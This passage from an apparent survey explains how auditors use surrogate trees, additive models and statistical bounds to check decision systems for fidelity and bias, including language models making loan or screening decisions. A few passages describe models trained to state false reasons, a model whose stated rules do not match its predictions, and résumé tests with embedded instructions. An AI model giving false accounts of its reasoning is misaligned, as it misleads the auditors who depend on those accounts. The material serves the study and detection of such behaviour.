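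Other kinds of explanation can be even more informative. Suppose a system adds up weighted features and approves anyone above a threshold. If the company returns the nearest case with a different answer, an auditor needs only one query to find out which features affect the decision. The shortest route across the threshold changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature that stays the same has a weight of zero.

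These guarantees depend on the company's honesty. Yadav and colleagues point out that the auditor cannot detect when the company takes both its answers and its explanations from a model other than the one it actually uses. They propose giving the model to a trusted third party who answers the queries. If only the explanations are false, the auditor may catch the company by changing a supposedly unused feature and getting a different answer. The auditor also has to know that the system is a tree. A surrogate's paths cannot replace the system's own, because they show only which features the surrogate uses.

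### Limits on a fairness gap

An auditor can measure unequal treatment by comparing approval rates in random samples from two groups and reporting the gap with its margin of error, calculated as for the fairness constraints earlier. This requires no tree or other surrogate and no assumption about the system's form.

Random sampling can take thousands of queries if the auditor needs a precise answer. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this number with BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor). BAFA measures the difference in AUC between two groups, which shows whether a system ranks cases better for one group than for the other. The auditor needs a pool of texts with known correct labels and groups, but can choose which ones to send to the system.

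BAFA uses surrogates to bound the gap between the groups, not to explain the system. It looks for two small language models that reproduce all the scores observed so far, within a tolerance, one with the largest possible gap and the other with the smallest. These two gaps are the ends of the interval. BAFA then queries the system on the texts where the two surrogates disagree most, since the answers are likely to rule out at least one of them, and repeats the search until the interval is narrow enough.

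Hartmann and colleagues tested this on a hate speech detector with a deliberately large gap of about 0.14, and on GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's occupations from short biographies. They compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group in proportion to its size.

| | Hate speech detector | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Queries for an average error of 0.02, BAFA | 144 | 340 |
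| Queries for an average error of 0.02, stratified sampling | 5,956 | 1,748 |
| Share of BAFA's intervals that contained the true gap | 95.4% | 33.3% |

BAFA needed far fewer queries in both cases, but its intervals for GPT-4.1-mini missed the true gap two times out of three. The average miss was about 0.01, counting intervals that contained the gap as zero. An error of this size can matter because the gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045.

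This is probably because the hate speech detector belongs to the same model family as the surrogates and GPT-4.1-mini does not. The interval is reliable only if some surrogate can closely match the audited system, which is similar to assuming realizability. The search for the largest and smallest gaps may also stop too early, because optimising neural networks does not guarantee the best solution. Hartmann and colleagues accept that when no surrogate closely matches the system, the interval is a practical indicator and not a guarantee. They add that even a good interval applies only to one metric at one point in time. An auditor could use BAFA to quickly find where a gap might exist and then confirm it with a random sample.

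### Exact agreement with boosted trees

A sample can prove that a tree agrees with a system on every possible input only if it contains all of those inputs. An auditor who can see inside the system can sometimes prove agreement by logic instead. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that turns a random forest or a set of boosted trees into the smallest single tree with exactly the same predictions. Finding that tree is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a given tree matches such a model on every input.

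In *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues bring a decision tree closer to exact agreement with a boosted model one correction at a time. In their example, a bank's boosted model adds the values of two small trees and approves a loan if the total is above zero. In effect, it approves customers who earn more than 30 thousand and have a permanent job. The bank's readable decision tree also approves some other customers, including one who earns 25 thousand, has a permanent job and has repaid an earlier loan.

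To correct the tree, the method first searches for conditions that guarantee the boosted model's answer. For anyone who earns 30 or less, the first small tree contributes −1 and the second at most 1, so the total is never above zero. The method then adds the rule "refuse anyone who earns 30 or less" to the readable tree and removes any questions that are no longer needed. This corrects the tree's answer for this customer and for similar customers who have not repaid a loan.

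Audemard and colleagues prove that every correction reduces the set of inputs on which the two models disagree and never creates a new disagreement. Retraining the tree with additional cases does not guarantee this. On a dataset about biodegradable chemicals, repeated retraining lowered agreement on the test cases from 86.8 to 76.3 percent.

The researchers kept correcting each tree until it matched the boosted model on all test cases. The drawback is the size of the result.

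| Data | Agreement at the start | Corrections | Nodes at the start | Nodes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 93.3% | 38 | 63 | 193 |
| Bank marketing | 90.8% | 125 | 408 | 9,322 |
| Biodegradation | 86.8% | 42 | 30 | 57,826 |

A tree with 57,826 nodes is too large for a person to read, but a computer can still query it. Finding a minimal set of conditions behind one prediction took an average of 0.007 seconds with a corrected COMPAS tree and 23 seconds with the boosted model. A tree that matches a model's predictions on every input can be much larger. When Audemard and colleagues ran a faster, approximate version of Vidal and Schiffer's algorithm on forests of only 10 trees, it finished within four hours on two of 13 datasets. The resulting tree for COMPAS had 7.8 million nodes.

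The final agreement of 100 percent does not estimate agreement on new cases, because the tree was corrected on the same cases used to test it. But an auditor can get a limit for new cases by using the fresh-sample certificate on the original tree before correcting it. Suppose the certificate shows that this tree disagrees with the boosted model on at most 8.9 percent of applicants. Corrections only remove disagreements, so the same limit holds for every later version of the tree, even if the auditor uses the certification sample to make the corrections. Certifying a lower limit requires new cases.

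## Trees that show where a system goes wrong

A tree that imitates a whole system uses many of its splits on cases the system handles well. An auditor looking for faults can instead fit a model to the differences between the system's scores and real outcomes, or between its treatment of different groups. This model can be much smaller because it doesn't have to describe the rest of the system's behavior.

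### Comparing scores with outcomes

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for auditors who cannot query the system. The auditor needs only a table of past cases with the system's score, the real outcome and some of the features. The auditor trains one model, the mimic, to predict the score and another, the outcome model, to predict the real outcome. If a feature affects the two models' predictions differently, the system may be misjudging people.

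Tan and colleagues use additive models for both the mimic and the outcome model, rather than decision trees, because it is not obvious how to compare two trees that may use different splits in a different order. They build each feature's contribution from many shallow trees, and an auditor can then subtract one model's contributions from the other's. Suppose that less than a year in a job adds 0.8 to the mimic's predicted risk and 0.1 to the outcome model's. The lender then seems to penalise new jobs far more than the repayment records justify. A confidence interval for the difference shows whether it could be due to chance.

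*Distill-and-Compare* needs two additive models of the same kind, but a tree can compare any two models. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) describes a method that labels each case by whether the models agree, fits a tree to these labels and keeps the branches that predict disagreement. For the baseline and surrogate trees from the first section, these branches would contain people with clean records and new jobs, and people with a missed payment and a good income.

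Tan and colleagues first tried their method on two scores whose inputs they knew. One was a formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It adds three points for a suspicious object, one for visible criminal activity and one for a bulge in the person's clothing. The mimic model, trained on 126,457 stops, recovered exactly these weights, with zero for every other feature.

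The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, as a victim or an offender. The published data contain 16 features, and the police say they used eight of them. The mimic gave weight only to those eight. The outcome model also gave weight to the others, which include race and sex, so those features contained predictive information that the score did not use.

### Where COMPAS and Lending Club differ from outcomes

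For COMPAS, the two models agreed about the effect of earlier offences but differed on several other features.

| Feature | Mimic of COMPAS compared with the outcome model |
|---|---|
| Age 18 or 19 | Low risk, although the outcome model puts risk highest at this age |
| Race | Higher risk for African Americans and lower risk for white people |
| Sex | Higher risk for women and lower risk for men |

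An auditor can use these differences to decide where to look, but they do not reveal the cause. Only 3 percent of the people in the data were aged 18 to 20, so both models had little data for that age group. COMPAS may also have a simpler form than the mimic. The outcomes themselves may reflect past discrimination against African Americans. If they do, the outcome model overstates this group's risk, and the true gap between COMPAS and actual behaviour is larger than measured.

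Lending Club, an online lender, grades its loans by risk. Among its loans from 2007 to 2011, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US housing crisis, than in later years. This pattern was much weaker in the model trained to mimic the company's grades. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club may have been slow to update its own model as conditions changed.

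### A test for missing features

An auditor's table may lack information that the system used. Suppose a lender's score uses savings, but the auditor's table omits them. The mimic will then predict scores poorly for people with unusually large or small savings. If savings also affect repayment, the outcome model's errors will be larger for those people too. Tan and colleagues therefore test whether the two models' errors rise and fall together.

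| Score | Correlation between the two models' errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Lending Club | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| New York weapon formula | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Chicago police | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Only COMPAS shows a clear correlation, which suggests that ProPublica's data lack inputs that COMPAS used. Other evidence supports this. Every mimic, even a random forest, had a typical error (root mean square) of at least 2 points on the ten-point scale. Adding 3,000 people to the training data lowered the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of cases was probably not the main problem. Northpointe also collects far more variables than ProPublica obtained.

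However, the correlation is weak and could have another cause, such as a group of people who are hard for any model to predict. The test also cannot detect a missing feature that influences the score but is unrelated to the outcome. An auditor would particularly want to know about such a feature, because the system would be scoring people on something irrelevant.

Missing inputs also complicate the findings about race and sex. If COMPAS uses a variable that is correlated with race but missing from the data, the mimic may attribute that variable's effect to race.

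### Trees fitted to errors

An error tree is useful when an auditor doesn't know which groups to compare. It is trained to separate the cases a system gets right from those it gets wrong, and each path through the tree describes a group in plain conditions. An auditor who already knows which two groups to compare can measure the gap directly, using the methods in the previous section.

Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* documents a tool of this kind. For each group in the tree, the tool displays the error rate, the group's share of all errors and the number of cases. In *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis*, Besmira Nushi (2021) gives the example of a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The model errs on 23.65 percent of people overall, but on 96.77 percent of those who are married, have capital gains above $4,401 and have more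 than 12 years of education.

The number of cases matters as much as the error rate. Thirty errors among 31 people give a rate of 96.77 percent, and so do 300 errors among 310, but the larger group is much stronger evidence. Neither page describes a test of whether a group's high error rate is due to chance.

### The price of searching

A search for groups with high error rates will find some even if the system is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of being wrong about each person, and an auditor examines 800 separate groups of 500 people each. The average error rate will be close to 20 percent, but the worst group will typically have a rate of about 26 percent.

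A search can easily involve this many groups. Twenty yes-or-no features give 40 groups with one condition, such as "self-employed" or "not self-employed". The features also form 190 pairs, each with four combinations of answers, which adds 760 groups with two conditions and brings the total to 800.

To be 95 percent confident about all the groups at once, the auditor needs a wider margin for each. If *m* is the number of groups and *n* the number of people in one of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

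√(ln(2*m* / δ) / 2*n*)

The 2 before *m* is there because the estimate may be too high or too low. With δ = 0.05, the margins for a group of 500 people are as follows.

| Groups the auditor could have chosen | Number of groups | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One group, named in advance | 1 | 6.1 points |
| Groups with one or two conditions | 800 | 10.2 points |
| Groups with up to three conditions | 9,920 | 11.4 points |
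| Groups with any number of conditions | About 3.5 billion | 16.0 points |

The first 800 groups add about four points to the margin, and billions more add only another six. For an error tree with five leaves, the margin must account for all the groups the algorithm could have chosen, not just those five, because it chose them after seeing the errors.

### Finding groups on one half and testing them on the other

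An auditor can avoid most of this increase in the margin by splitting the data at random, searching one half freely and testing only the most suspicious groups on the other. If the auditor tests one group with 500 members in the second half, the margin is again 6.1 points, rising to 7.3 points for five groups of that size.

Splitting the data makes the test less precise, since it uses only half the members of each group. If the auditor used all 1,000 members and corrected for 800 possible groups, the margin would be 7.2 points, slightly better than testing five groups on one half. Splitting is more useful in large searches. With 3.5 billion possible groups, the margin for 1,000 people without splitting would be 11.3 points. Splitting also works when the auditor has tried so many ideas that nobody can count the groups.

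Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) built this approach into *FairTest*, a tool for developers. It uses a tree to find groups in which a protected attribute, such as race or income, is most strongly associated with the system's output or errors. At each step, it chooses the split that gives the strongest average association in the resulting groups. It then tests the groups on separate data with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more groups. With 224 groups, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/224, the next below 0.05/223, and so on until one fails.

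Tramèr and colleagues tested the tool on a simulation of online prices at Staples, an office supplies chain. The simulated shop gave a discount to customers within 20 miles of a rival's store. Nationally, 6 percent of both low-income and high-income people paid the higher price. Among white Californians, the shares were 8 percent for those with low incomes and 4 percent for those with high incomes, and among Black men in New York they were 4 and 1 percent. The search produced 224 suspicious groups, of which 100 passed the test. The final report listed only 21, because it left out any group whose disparity was no stronger than in a larger group containing it.

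Follow-up questions also need fresh data, so a developer using *FairTest* must decide in advance how many rounds of testing to allow. With data reserved for three rounds, the Staples report shrank from 21 groups to 13, although the worst-affected group stayed the same.

A statistically significant difference is not necessarily a fault. Tramèr and colleagues used half of the records from a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. In these records, the university admitted 32 percent of women and 48 percent of men. Within departments, however, the only significant difference was in one that admitted 85 percent of women and 63 percent of men. Women's lower overall rate was largely due to the departments they applied to.

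In another case, the explanation pointed to a remedy. A model that predicted hospital visits made larger errors for older patients. Among people who had previously needed urgent care, the average error was 1.07 for those aged 61 to 99 and 0.33 for younger patients. The link between age and error almost disappeared for high-confidence predictions. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that an insurer could adjust premiums only for patients with high-confidence predictions, about half of the total.

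### Searching every subgroup

Greedy error trees can miss a badly treated group for the same reason greedy trees can miss a good rule. For example, they may overlook errors that mainly affect women under 40 and men over 40. *FairTest* can find some patterns of this kind because it searches for associations within groups, but it also builds its tree greedily and doesn't guarantee finding the worst group.

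*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixed-integer solver to search exactly for the subgroup whose share differs most between two populations, such as approved and refused applicants. If women with disabilities make up 3 percent of approved applicants and 11 percent of refused ones, their discrepancy is 8 percentage points. Each subgroup is defined by a combination of conditions, and the solver rules out many combinations at once, much as branch and bound does for trees.

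The researchers tested the method on ten datasets from the US census, with up to 14 protected features and more than five billion possible subgroups. In all but 13 runs, the solver found the worst subgroup and proved it was the worst within ten minutes.

This proof is similar to a certificate of optimality for a tree. It shows that no subgroup of at least ten people in the sample, defined by the chosen features, has a larger discrepancy. An auditor who finds a maximum of 2 points can therefore rule out larger discrepancies among these subgroups in the sample, which a greedy search can't do.

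The guarantee depends on which measure is used. Suppose a system is wrong about 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, and an auditor compares those 1,000 with the other 9,000.

| Subgroup | Error rate | Share of wrong cases | Share of right cases | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 100% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.0 points |
| 2,000 people | 15% | 30.0% | 18.9% | 11.1 points |

The exact search selects the larger subgroup, even though the system is wrong about every member of the smaller one. An auditor concerned about small groups would instead need to search for the group with the highest error rate, subject to a minimum size.

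Conclusions about people outside the sample again require a margin of error. Němeček and colleagues prove one that holds for every subgroup at once. With 20 yes-or-no features and 10,000 people from each population, their margin is 18.8 points at 95 percent confidence. This is wider than necessary, partly because the proof includes an unneeded factor of two. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly gives 7.3 points. The number of people needed for a given margin grows only in proportion to the number of features, although the number of subgroups grows exponentially.

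The search includes both broad and very specific subgroups. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that a measure limited to the most specific subgroups lacks data. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a million ways, and in most samples many of those combinations would have no people.

*humancompatible.detect* (2025) presents a toolkit that combines the exact search with a separate check of whether bias against a given subgroup stays within a chosen tolerance. An auditor could run the search on one half of the data and the check on the other.

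### The Amazon audit and the choice of mimic

Some auditors can collect only a system's public outputs. For *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* (2021), reporters at the news outlet The Markup ran thousands of popular searches on Amazon and analysed the 3,492 that returned at least one of Amazon's own brands or a product available only there. These products made up 5.8 percent of the results but took 19.5 percent of the top positions. Competing brands made up 76.9 percent of the results and took 20.8 percent of the top positions, while paid placements took the rest.

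The reporters also trained a random forest of 500 trees, each at most three questions deep. For 1,415 pairs of products, it predicted which of the first two unpaid results Amazon had put first.

| Information available to the forest | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| All seven features | 73.2% |
| All except whether it is an Amazon brand | 63.5% |
| All except the number of reviews | 69.9% |
| All except whether Amazon is the seller | 72.4% |
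| Only whether it is an Amazon brand | 70.7% |
| Only whether Amazon is the seller | 61.5% |

Amazon said it does not favour its own brands in search results. The reporters had limited click data and no sales figures, and they did not analyse prices, so the brand may partly be a proxy for something else that Amazon uses.

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the audit in *Rule of Thumb* to show how much an audit's findings can depend on the auditor's mimic. They trained five mimics with accuracies between 69 and 72 percent and explained them with methods such as SHAP, which estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a prediction. In a forest with The Markup's settings, brand was the most important feature, followed by reviews. A forest with standard settings was equally accurate but gave the features different importance. A company could therefore dispute an audit by producing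 another mimic that predicts just as well. This is another example of the Rashomon effect, which also affects audits that rely on a single surrogate tree.

The objection is convincing for audits that rely on SHAP explanations of one mimic, but The Markup's audit did not use SHAP. Its counts of top positions require no model, and a forest given only the brand can do little more than apply one simple rule. The results from removing features depend on the forest, so an auditor should check whether they hold for other accurate models.

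Rawal and colleagues propose instead fitting an additive model to Amazon's rankings while randomly hiding some of the features. A feature is important if knowing it changes the prediction a lot, on average, whatever else is known. They say this avoids the need for a mimic, but their additive model also learns to predict Amazon's rankings from the collected data, so the result still depends on the kind of model they chose.

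Rawal and colleagues' method also ranks brand first, which supports The Markup's main finding. It gives considerable importance to whether Amazon is the seller, which they take as a new sign that Amazon may favour other companies' products when it sells them itself. The Markup's results suggest a simpler explanation, that the seller matters mainly because it indicates the brand. Amazon sells nearly all of its own brands, so the seller is a useful predictor when the forest leaves out brand, but it adds only 0.8 points of accuracy when brand is included. The counts do not support the new claim either. Competing products that other companies both sold and shipped made up 5.8 percent of results and took 4.2 percent of top positions, a much better ratio than for competing brands as a whole.

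## Trees fitted to language models' decisions

A language model can read a whole loan application and reply "approve" or "refuse". Companies now sell models for this kind of task, and *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers one called GPT-6 Luna Decisions. When the output is one of a few labels, an auditor can fit a surrogate tree to it, as with any other system that answers queries. But a text has no fixed list of features, a change of wording can change the answer, and the same text can get different answers on different calls.

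### The procedure

Suppose a lender's language model reads descriptions of applicants. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. List features that might matter, such as a missed payment, an income above €3,000, a year or more in the job, a guarantor, self-employment and an age under 25.
2. Write a template that turns any combination of features into a description. Six yes-or-no features give 64 combinations.
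3. Submit each description ten times with the lender's own prompt, which takes 640 queries.
4. Fit a tree to the answers. Programs that find optimal trees can do this without modification if the model's answers replace the real outcomes, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out.
5. Test the finished tree on real applications that played no part in building it.

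The last step is especially important for language models because the artificial descriptions contain only six facts, while a real application may also mention a divorce or a hobby, or contain a spelling mistake. A tree that matches the model on all 64 combinations can still differ from it on real applications. The study of "he" and "she" described earlier has a similar limit, since it covered only sentences from one template.

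The way the lender presents a case can also affect the model's decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of résumé screening, varies candidates' qualifications, the order of presentation, cues to their identity and instructions embedded in their documents. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) presents the same request with past cases that are all labelled as approved, all labelled as denied, or unlabelled. If a lender's prompt includes past cases and the tree has no feature for them, their effect will look like noise.

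### Who names the features

A tree can't use a feature that nobody thought of, so some researchers have a language model suggest features. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026), a language model compares batches of successful and failed outputs and proposes yes-or-no properties that might separate them. A program then uses boosted trees to turn these properties into if-then rules. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts rules that assign a label if one concept appears in a text, even when certain others also appear. For one safety model, the rules' fidelity ranged from 71 to 98 percent across seven datasets, so high fidelity on one kind of text is weak evidence of high fidelity on another.

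*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the features from inside the model. The method translates a classifier's internal activity into words from its vocabulary, then uses these words as variables in a small rule that reproduces the classifier's decisions. On six tasks, such as detecting spam and toxic comments, rules with one internal variable matched 76.7 percent of decisions on average, and rules with 16 matched 88.8 percent. On five of the tasks, rules with 32 words taken from the text itself matched only 74.6 percent, compared with 80.4 percent for rules with one internal variable.

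These rules are short logical formulas and weighted sums, not trees, although a formula with five variables is easy to rewrite as a tree. The variable "amazing" can be active when the word is not in the text, so an auditor cannot check it against the text. The rules are also least faithful when the classifiers are wrong, which is when an auditor most needs them. They reproduced only 66.2 percent of the decisions on 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor usually lacks.

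### Wording

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) examines how much of the variation in models' loan decisions comes from the applicant's profile, the wording of the prompt, and repeated runs of the same prompt. For two of Google's Gemma models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, the profile accounted for most of the explainable variation. For some other models, the variation looked more like random noise than a response to the applicant.

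An auditor can submit each case in several phrasings and include the phrasing as a feature when fitting the tree. If the tree splits on the phrasing, the auditor has found a fault in the system. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* reports that, for three decision models, low confidence predicted which decisions would change if the table or question were rewritten. If a model outputs its confidence, the auditor can use it to choose which cases to rephrase.

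### Random answers

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* uses as test cases 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one, two or three of four decisions. A tree that gives each request a single answer cannot reliably match a model whose decisions on the same request vary.

Suppose a lender's model gives each of 800 applicants the same answer every time and approves each of another 200 applicants 70 percent of the time. The best possible tree matches the 800 fixed answers, approves the other 200 applicants, and agrees with the model in 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 94 percent of cases. Two calls to the model about the same applicant agree in only 80 + (0.7² + 0.3²) × 20 = 91.6 percent of cases. An auditor who required 95 percent fidelity would therefore reject every tree, even though the best one agrees with the model more often than a second call to the model would.

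Taking a majority vote over several calls makes the answers look more stable than they are. With five calls per applicant, the majority answer is approval for about 84 percent of the 200 borderline applicants. But the lender calls the model only once per applicant and refuses 30 percent of this group. A leaf should therefore show the share of approvals, not just the more common answer.

If a leaf shows 70 percent approvals, the model may give every applicant in it a 70 percent chance of approval, or it may always approve 70 percent of them and always refuse the rest because of a feature missing from the tree. The auditor can tell which by submitting each case twice. If every applicant has a 70 percent chance, the two answers differ for 42 percent of applicants (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the answers never differ, the auditor should look for the missing feature.

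The earlier fresh-sample certificate still holds if the model is called once for each sampled applicant, because the applicant and the model's random answer then form a single random draw. Ten calls for each of 1,000 applicants provide only 1,000 independent cases.

### Surrogates for medical predictions

The most detailed example of the procedure comes from medicine and uses regression instead of trees. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, simulated 20,000 patients with 20 risk factors for heart disease. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten times each for every patient's ten-year risk, then fitted a weighted sum of the risk factors to the answers. The models' answers were inconsistent even with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero.

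In a second experiment, the models used patients' age, sex, race and creatinine level to estimate how well their kidneys filter blood. A 2009 equation gave higher estimates for Black patients, an adjustment that medical societies have since abandoned. Han and colleagues fitted an equation of the same form to the models' answers.

| Source of the estimate | Black patients' estimate compared with otherwise identical white patients |
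|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 15.9% higher |
| GPT-4 | 15.3% higher |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% higher |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.8% higher |

An estimate that is too high can delay the diagnosis of kidney disease. A small tree might have missed this bias because its few splits would probably go to creatinine and age, which have larger effects. Gender was similarly missing from some of the trees for students' grades. Regression is better for measuring the effect of a feature the auditor already suspects, while a tree is better for finding unsuspected combinations of features.

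Simulated patients and repeated calls work as well for trees as for regression, but drawing each category equally often does not. Han and colleagues did this, reasoning that the proportions should not affect regression coefficients in a large sample. The proportions do affect a greedy tree, whose first question may be different if half of the simulated patients have a rare disease.

Han and colleagues support their heart-disease surrogates by showing that they predict real heart attacks and strokes. Among 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, the surrogate for GPT-4 scored 0.736 on a measure similar to AUC, compared with 0.726 for a standard risk calculator. They argue that a surrogate with poor predictions would offer no relevant insights, but these scores are evidence of accuracy rather than fidelity to the language model. They also prefer the surrogates' smooth estimates to the language models'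 own, which cluster around certain values. Smooth estimates help a doctor who wants a better calculator, but an auditor needs to describe the clusters because they are part of the language model's behaviour. A tree might reproduce the clusters better, since it gives everyone in a leaf the same value.

### Recovering a hidden tree from ten answers

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested auditors on language models whose rules were known to be trees. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars, choosing films or violating safety policies. Each copy learned a random tree of depth one to four that used some of ten named fields. The auditor saw a copy's answers to ten random cases and had to predict its answers to 90 others.

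One auditor was GPT-5.1, which wrote a rule that another language model applied. The other was a program that sampled many trees consistent with the ten answers and took their majority vote. The table gives both auditors' accuracy for copies that had not learned to explain themselves.

| Depth of the hidden tree | GPT-5.1's rule | Vote among trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 86.6% |
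| 3 | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 58.2% |

At depth four, both were close to guessing. The vote had a great advantage over a real auditor because realizability almost held, with every copy matching its tree in more than 95 percent of test cases. The main obstacle was the limited number of queries. A full tree of depth four has 16 leaves, and if they are equally likely, ten random cases reach only 7.6 of them on average, so the auditor learns nothing directly about the rest. Accuracy rose with more queries, and Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the auditor choose each query based on earlier answers, as TREPAN does when it generates cases for a particular leaf.

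Access to the copies' internals helped a little. A method that traces how strongly each field affects the output raised GPT-5.1's average accuracy from 75.0 to 79.7 percent. Several other popular tools for inspecting neural networks made almost no difference.

### Stated reasons

Unlike most opaque systems, a language model can give reasons for its decisions, but an auditor who reads the tree directly from those reasons may be misled if they are false. Zhong and colleagues trained some copies of a model to give their true reasons and others to give false ones based on unrelated fields. GPT-5.1's accuracy as the auditor rose from 73.0 percent without reasons to 81.8 percent with the true ones, but fell from 75.0 to 73.1 percent with the false ones.

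In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's answers are consistent with its stated reasons. They ask the model for a label, a probability and a list of weighted factors. They then change the weights slightly and ask for a new probability based on them. For a loan, the model might give "missed payment" a weight of 0.5, and the auditor would ask what probability it would give if the weight were 0.4. After repeating this many times, the researchers fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from the weights.

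Across four language models and three collections of text, the formulas explained 16 to 42 percent of the variation in the probabilities. In another test, a language model rewrote the texts to reflect the changed weights, and the formulas predicted the new probabilities better than a constant guess. For medical cases, three gastroenterologists judged whether each factor pointed in the right direction. Their agreement was 0.70 with the formula for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.46 with the one for Mistral Large, compared with 0.64 among the physicians.

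These results show some consistency, but the changed weights appear in the model's instructions. The model could therefore respond to a factor by following instructions, even if that factor played no part in its original answer. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the factors caused the decision, for this reason. The physicians judged whether the reasons are medically plausible, and their judgements do not show whether the model used those reasons.

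An auditor fitting a tree can take candidate features from the model's stated reasons, then test them by changing the facts of the case. For example, the auditor can remove a missed payment from an application and see whether the decision changes.

### Open and cheap models as stand-ins

Thousands of queries to a commercial model can be expensive, and its owner may limit them. An auditor might therefore study a free model that usually gives the same answers. The surrogate is then another language model instead of a tree. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

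Researchers gave language models yes-or-no questions about short passages and measured each model's confidence in "yes". They then removed one sentence at a time and measured how much that confidence changed. For the median pair of models, one model's confidence explained 72 percent of the variation in the other's, but the effects of removing sentences from one model's passages explained only 45 percent of the variation in the other's effects. When single words were removed instead, this fell to 17 percent. Models that give similar answers therefore often rely on different evidence.

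Part of this gap arises because good models agree on correct answers. The two figures are 50 and 43 percent when the correct answer is "yes", and 41 and 43 percent when it is "no". The stand-in also works better when one sentence strongly supports its answer. In those cases, Qwen 2.5 14B identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent in the rest. Guessing would succeed 29 percent of the time.

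A tree fitted to a stand-in model is two approximations away from the system under audit. If the tree agrees with the open model on 95 percent of applicants, and the open model agrees with the lender's model on 90 percent, the tree's fidelity to the lender's model can be anywhere from 85 to 95 percent. The auditor can avoid this uncertainty by building the tree with the open model and then measuring its fidelity with fresh queries to the lender's model.

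Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, add a similar check. They use LIME and Kernel SHAP, which explain a single answer by altering the input about 1,000 times and fitting a simple linear model to the results. Explaining 50 answers from GPT-4o this way takes 50,000 queries. Their method sends most of these queries to a cheap model if it passes two tests. First, on a sample of up to 50 inputs, the cheap model's explanations must be at least 90 percent as faithful as the expensive model's. Then, for each later input, the two models must give the same answer; otherwise, the method uses the expensive model.

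This reduced the cost to 9.5 percent of what direct explanations cost. The 90 percent threshold is relative to how well direct explanations perform. If they match the expensive model 80 percent of the time, explanations that match it 72 percent of the time can pass. Liu and colleagues also repeat the first test after every new input until the result is clear, which raises the risk of a false pass above the stated level. In their experiments, 98.9 percent of the passes were correct on average. An auditor could similarly test whether a cheap model is suitable for building a surrogate tree, by fitting small trees to both models' answers and comparing how closely the trees match the expensive model.

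### A language model against simple models on tables

Before building a surrogate for a language model, an auditor should ask whether a baseline tree would make better decisions than the model. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 by giving it small tables of labelled examples and asking it to label new rows, without tools or further training. The paper compared it with eight standard methods, including random forests and boosted trees but no single small tree.

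Claude labeled about 64 percent of the rows correctly across 11 datasets. It scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 matches always guessing the most common label and 1 matches the best standard method. It did well with two columns and worse as the number of columns grew. When the researchers spread the same information over 16 or more columns, on most datasets it did no better than always guessing the most common label. The standard methods stayed level or improved.

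This supports using a tree for a decision based only on numbers in a table, but the test is narrow. The researchers mixed the columns at random to vary their number, which removes any meaning a language model could use. Newer language models may do better, and a model with tools could train a tree itself. Garnelo works for a company that develops models for tables.

Garnelo and Czarnecki also compared Claude's predictions with those of 252 versions of standard models. On tasks with two columns, the closest model agreed with Claude on 91.6 percent of cases. On the main datasets, which have more columns, no model agreed with it on more than 64.8 percent. A surrogate tree might still match Claude on wider tables, because it would be trained on Claude's answers, while the 252 models were trained on the real labels. Claude also described its rule for 20 simple tasks, and those results are more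 worrying for auditors. In four of the tasks, its predictions largely fit the data but its stated rule did not, and in ten, neither did.

### Trees that a language model writes

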